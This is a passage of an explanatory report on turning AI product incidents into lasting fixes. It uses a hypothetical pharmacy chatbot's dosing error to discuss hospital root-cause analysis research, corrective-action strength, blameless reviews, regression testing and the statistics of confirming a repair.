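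The 38.3% figure for "people" includes Microsoft's own engineers as well as customers, so it isn't the share of incidents that came from complaints. In a closer study of serious cases, 14.5% involved bad output or a faulty content filter, and the rest were slow performance or failed deployments. Users often reported the bad outputs, but the paper gives no separate percentage for them. The data come from one company and end in early 2024, and monitors may have improved since. They also exclude incidents that nobody noticed.

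These records also show why an incident file should stay open after the service recovers. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the serious incidents, but engineers ended only 7.6% with a code change. They often used a quicker fix, such as returning to an earlier version, and 19.7% of the incidents ended without intervention. If a record is marked only "resolved", a later reader can't tell whether the fault is still there.

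Reports from people take more work to handle. Staff had to pass 14.3% of them to a different team, compared with about 9% of reports from monitors. Monitors' reports usually name the failing service and often link to instructions for fixing it. A company can make complaints easier to handle by automatically attaching the conversation, its time, and the model and index versions.

The pharmacy should log even complaints that seem mistaken. If a customer says the chatbot gave her the wrong dose and staff find nothing wrong, a second complaint a week later may show that the first was right. The log should also count the dose questions the chatbot answers each week, since only the pharmacy can know that number and three complaints in 300 answers would be far more alarming than three in 300,000.

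## Studies of whether incident reviews prevent repeats

An incident review prevents a repeat only if staff use its findings to make a change that removes a cause. Most of the evidence on whether reviews work comes from hospitals and the US military, because they have reviewed their failures for decades.

### From a finding to a closed action

Quality rules for medical devices distinguish between a correction, which only repairs the fault at hand, a corrective action, which removes the fault's cause, and a preventive action, which removes the cause of a fault that hasn't happened yet. After the pharmacy's double doses, deleting the withdrawn leaflet is a correction, and making the index software reject withdrawn leaflets is a corrective action. If staff then realise that the chatbot could confuse two strengths of a children's syrup, and fix that before anyone asks about it, that is a preventive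 action.

Corrections usually come first and make the symptoms disappear, so teams can be tempted to stop there. To prevent that, the record needs an entry for each step from the finding until the action is closed.

| Step | Entry in the pharmacy's record |
|---|---|
| Finding | An update put a withdrawn leaflet back into the index, and 12 customers got a double dose |
| Cause | The index software accepts leaflets that the pharmacy has withdrawn |
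| Action | Make the software reject any leaflet marked as withdrawn |
| Owner | The head of the team that runs the index, by name |
| Deadline | 30 April |
| Test of effect | Try to load 50 withdrawn leaflets, then check every update for a year |
| Closure | Someone other than the owner confirms the results |

The model's failure to detect the mismatched tablet strengths needs its own set of entries. Peerally et al. (2016) argue that the term "root cause analysis" itself encourages people to look for a single cause and tell a simple story, when several causes usually interact.

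Healthcare guidance keeps an action open after the change is installed, which is when engineers often consider it finished. ASHRM's *After Your Root Cause Analysis Tip Sheet* (2025), from an association of US healthcare risk managers, recommends a follow-up meeting within 60 days of the analysis team's last one, where staff review the data, redesign actions that aren't working and escalate unfinished ones. They also audit the changes to confirm that people have kept to them for 12 to 18 months. A chatbot's developer might replace the model several times in that period, so the pharmacy should repeat its test after each replacement. By this standard, most of the fixes AI companies promised in their 2025 and 2026 reports are still at the "action" step.

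### Experiments on debriefs

The best controlled evidence concerns debriefs, also called after-action reviews, in which people discuss something they have just done and decide what to do differently. Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, find that debriefs improve performance: *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) and *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021).

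| | Tannenbaum and Cerasoli | Keiser and Arthur |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 46 samples with 2,136 teams or individuals | 61 studies with 915 teams and 3,499 individuals |
| Average effect (d) | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Outcome | Task performance | Several training outcomes, including attitudes, knowledge and task performance |
| Setting | 40 samples in simulations, 6 in real work | Mostly training, especially in the military and healthcare |

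The effect size, d, is the difference between the average scores with and without a debrief, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe a d of 0.67 as an improvement of about 25%. That figure matches a gain in rank, not a 25% drop in mistakes. If scores follow a bell curve, the average participant with a debrief would do better than 75% of those without one, instead of 50%.

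The true effect may be smaller. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's average falls to 0.54 without three unusually large results, and many of the studies didn't assign people to debriefs at random. Australian Catholic University rated the 2013 meta-analysis as modest in quality and the 2021 one as lower.

The tasks in these studies also differ from investigating an incident. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary written for child welfare agencies, lists examples such as simulated resuscitations of newborn babies, soldiers' navigation exercises and business decision games. In such studies, people practise a task, discuss it and soon do something similar again. An incident review usually deals with a rare failure, and much of the cause may lie in software, which doesn't learn from the discussion. Debriefs could make the pharmacy's staff faster at blocking bad answers, especially after practice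 exercises, but they wouldn't make the chatbot better at reading leaflets.

The two meta-analyses disagree on whether a recording helps. Keiser and Arthur find that reviews work better when people can consult an objective record of what happened, such as a video. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli find almost no difference between debriefs with such aids (effect size 0.66) and without them (0.62), but only six of their samples clearly had no aids. Keiser and Arthur are probably right, since their analysis is larger and later. Their finding is the closest there is to experimental evidence that a good record helps people learn, although a video of a short exercise is much easier to use than a file on a three-day incident.

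### Strong and weak actions

Safety specialists rank corrective actions by how much they depend on people remembering to do the right thing. Many hospitals use a version of this ranking from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The examples below apply it to AI by analogy.

| Strength | Typical actions in hospitals | Example for the pharmacy's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Barriers that make the error impossible, simpler processes, standard equipment | The model can't write a dose; the software inserts it from a table that pharmacists maintain |
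| Medium | Software improvements, checklists, audits | A strength check compares the leaflet with the customer's question |
| Weak | Training, new policies, warnings, double checks | Staff attend a course on updating the index |

Changes to an AI product can look stronger than they are. Adding "always check the tablet strength" to the system prompt belongs in the weak group, even though it feels like a software improvement. The model may not follow the instruction every time, so the change works more like a reminder to a busy nurse.

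After its restart, the pharmacy had a pharmacist read every answer about doses. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Action Hierarchy Tool* classes this kind of double check as weak, because a tired pharmacist can overlook a wrong number too. It's a reasonable temporary measure. *Guidelines for development of strong corrective actions*, from the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, allows weak actions until stronger ones are ready, but calls for at least one strong or medium action for each root cause.

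The ranking is plausible, but there is little evidence that it predicts which actions work. Hospitals borrowed such rankings from other industries with minimal testing, according to *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation in Local Health Care Incident Investigations* (Lea, Lawton and colleagues, 2023). Some of the distinctions are also odd, since the version used in the study counts a new policy as weak but an improved policy as medium. A strong action can also address the wrong cause. For example, a table of correct doses won't help a customer if the chatbot looks up the wrong medicine.

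### Root-cause analysis in hospitals

Hospitals mostly choose weak actions. Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, examined 302 root-cause analyses from 2001 to 2008 at one large teaching hospital in New York State. Only 106 of them proposed any changes. Training was the most common proposal, at 20% of 499. Together with counselling, changes to policy and reminders of existing policy, it made up just over half. (The paper's abstract gives the total as 731, but its percentages fit 499.)

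The same kinds of event kept happening. In 25 cases, surgeons left an object inside a patient. After one case involving a sponge, the review team concluded that the hospital's rules for counting sponges were "effective as written despite this occurrence" and proposed to re-emphasise them at staff meetings. Kellogg and colleagues blame the repeats on the quality of the proposed solutions. They may be right, but the study has no comparison group, so it can't show how many objects surgeons would have left behind without the reviews.

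Later studies found a similar pattern in other hospitals.

| Study | Actions examined | Strong | Medium | Weak | Unclear or unranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lea and colleagues | 4,579 recommendations from ten earlier studies, including Kellogg and colleagues' | 5% | 20% | 46% | 29% |
| Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025), in *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* | Recommendations from 300 Australian investigations | 6% | 51% | 43% | None reported |
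| *Putting the ‘Action’ in RCA2* | 148 actions after 67 events at a US hospital | 10% | 24% | 57% | 9% |

The share of strong actions is low in all three. The medium and weak shares are harder to compare because each team decides how to classify actions such as a revised policy.

Weak actions are popular partly because they are easy to finish. Staff at the US hospital completed 97.6% of the weak actions but 80.6% of the medium ones. A manager who tracks only the share of actions completed will favour training courses over redesigns. A company should report completion separately for each strength of action, alongside the results of the tests.

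A better method of investigation may not lead to stronger solutions. England's health service has replaced root-cause analysis with an approach that looks at how staff, tools and organisation interact. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) compared reports from before and after the change at one mental health organisation. The new reports involved patients and families more and considered the wider system better, but 89% of their proposed solutions were in the weakest group, compared with 82% before. With only seven reports of each kind, the rise may be due to chance, but there is no sign that solutions became stronger, as reformers had hoped.

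It is still unclear whether these analyses make patients safer. Martin-Delgado, Martínez-García and colleagues (2020) reviewed 21 studies in *How Much of Root Cause Analysis Translates into Improved Patient Safety* and found only two that could, to some extent, show an improvement. They conclude that root-cause analysis is useful for finding causes but not for putting effective measures in place. Shah, Falconer and Cimiotti (2022) reached a more hopeful result in *Does root cause analysis improve patient safety?*, a review of ten studies from Veterans Affairs hospitals. All ten reported improvements after the hospitals carried out the recommendations.

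The two reviews are compatible, because Shah and colleagues looked only at recommendations that hospitals had carried out, within one organisation with long experience of the method. Their ten studies were also retrospective and measured success in different ways. Hospitals tend to act after an unusually bad period, and the next period is often better even if the action does nothing. The ten results are therefore encouraging but not conclusive.

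Few hospitals seem to check whether incident reviews prevent repeats. None of the studies in Lea and colleagues' review gave comprehensive figures on whether incidents recurred. In one of them, local managers said 84% of completed actions had made things better or much better, but they had a reason to rate their own work well. A hospital leader interviewed for *Investigating the investigations* (2026) said, "No one checks later whether the recommendations actually made a difference." Most of the health workers surveyed for *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients* (2025) disagreed that hospitals reliably carry out recommendations or that the recommendations improve safety.

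Recurrence is also hard to measure. Lea and colleagues note that reporting systems catch only a minority of incidents, so reports might rise after a successful review because staff have learned what to look for. AI companies have an advantage here. The pharmacy, for example, can search its saved conversations for double doses without waiting for someone to report one.

### The case for and against blameless reviews

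Many organisations run "blameless" reviews, which focus on why a mistake was easy to make rather than who deserves punishment. The main argument for them is that frightened people hide information. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli cite research on performance appraisals in which people gave less accurate ratings when they knew managers would use the ratings for decisions about staff. Employees who expected punishment became defensive and shared less.

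Blame can also dominate a review. AHRQ PSNet's *Root Cause Analysis Gone Wrong* describes an error during a kidney transplant that caused the patient to lose the new kidney. The surgeon complained furiously about the "incompetence" of colleagues. The hospital's safety officer tried to run the analysis without judging anyone but had great difficulty keeping it focused.

The argument against blameless reviews is that they can obscure who was responsible. Suppose an engineer at the pharmacy loaded the withdrawn leaflet by accident, and a manager had twice refused to pay for a strength check. Reviewers who write that "the update process allowed an outdated document" are fair to the engineer but hide the manager's decisions. The problem is worse when the conduct was deliberate. Cruise's leaders discussed the dragging of the pedestrian and chose not to correct their public statement, which no checklist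 would have prevented.

There is little evidence on whether blameless or punitive reviews prevent more incidents. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli included only debriefs with a non-punitive purpose, so their results can't show that blameless reviews work better than punitive ones. Challinor and colleagues scored how well reports avoided the language of blame. The average rose from 0.86 to 1.57 out of 2 under the new approach, but the difference could be chance. They didn't measure whether staff then reported more incidents, and a rise in reporting could mean either more candour or more accidents. The best argument available for blameless reviews is still the belief that people report less when they fear a penalty, which is the basis for the waiver in US aviation.

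A company can keep most of the benefit of both approaches by treating honest mistakes differently from decisions. It shouldn't punish the engineer for the slip, but its review should name whoever decided to leave out the strength check, the reasons given at the time, and whoever now owns each corrective action. The protection shouldn't cover hiding evidence or changing the record.

Reviewers of AI products are also tempted to blame the model. The finding "the agent disobeyed its instructions" ends the search for causes too early, just as "the nurse was careless" does. People at the company chose the agent's permissions, tests and level of monitoring, and those are what a corrective action can change.

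### Turning an incident into a test

Unlike a hospital ward, a software company can recreate the circumstances of an incident thousands of times. Engineers do this with regression tests, which they repeat after every change to check that old faults haven't returned.

The pharmacy's test would contain the customer's question, the withdrawn leaflet and the rule that the answer must not recommend more than one 500 mg tablet. The test should check the dose rather than the exact wording, because the chatbot phrases its answers differently each time. It has to run whenever the pharmacy changes the index or system prompt or the developer changes the model, so the contract should require the developer to announce new versions in advance.

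Repeating one question many times can't show whether a fix fails on other wordings, as the pharmacy's first block on dose answers did. Suppose the repaired chatbot always fails on 2% of possible wordings and never on the rest. If staff pick one wording at random and repeat it 299 times, they have a 98% chance of seeing no failures. If they instead try 299 different wordings once each, that chance falls to about 0.2% (0.98^299).

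Staff can collect wordings from real conversations, with names removed, and ask a language model to produce more. Real wordings are more valuable because customers misspell the names of medicines and leave out details in ways a model may not imitate. A test set built from past incidents covers only known faults, so the company also has to monitor the live product.

### How many clean conversations prove a fix

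After a repair, a period without failures is weak evidence if the fault was rare to begin with. If a fault appears in a fraction p of conversations, the chance of seeing none in n independent conversations is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a limit of 1%, it requires about 300 safe answers, which is roughly how many the pharmacy collected before its restart. For a fault that appeared once in 10,000 conversations, the pharmacy would need about 30,000 conversations without the fault. If it stopped at 10,000, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no faults even if nothing had been fixed (0.9999^10,000).

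The last column below assumes a chatbot that handles 1,000 relevant conversations a week.

| How often the fault appeared | Chance of 10,000 clean conversations with nothing fixed | Clean conversations needed for 95% confidence | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Almost zero | 299 | 2 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 2,995 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 29,956 | 30 weeks |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 299,572 | Nearly 6 years |

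One failure in n conversations raises the upper limit on the failure rate from about 3/n to 4.7/n, so the pharmacy would then need roughly 47,000 conversations to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. It would also have to find out why the failure happened.

These numbers hold only if someone notices every failure. If complaints reveal only one failure in 12, as they had when the pharmacy opened its record, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations produces one complaint per 120,000 conversations. The pharmacy would then need about 360,000 conversations without a complaint. Checking the saved answers automatically would work much better.

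The conversations also have to be independent and typical of normal use. A customer who asks the same question three times provides little more information than one who asks once. Conversations from a quiet summer provide little evidence of how the chatbot will perform in the flu season, when people ask about different medicines.

Testing the trigger directly can avoid most of the wait. The overall failure rate is how often the trigger occurs multiplied by how often the chatbot fails when the trigger is present. Suppose an outdated leaflet turns up in one in 100 conversations. If staff put such leaflets into a test copy, ask 299 varied questions and find that all 299 answers are safe, they can be 95% confident that the chatbot fails less than 1% of the time when an outdated leaflet is present. The overall rate would then be below 1 in 10,000, after 299 tests instead of 30,000 conversations.

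This shortcut depends on knowing the trigger. Without the saved leaflet, the pharmacy staff would have to wait 30 weeks to learn whether the repair had worked.
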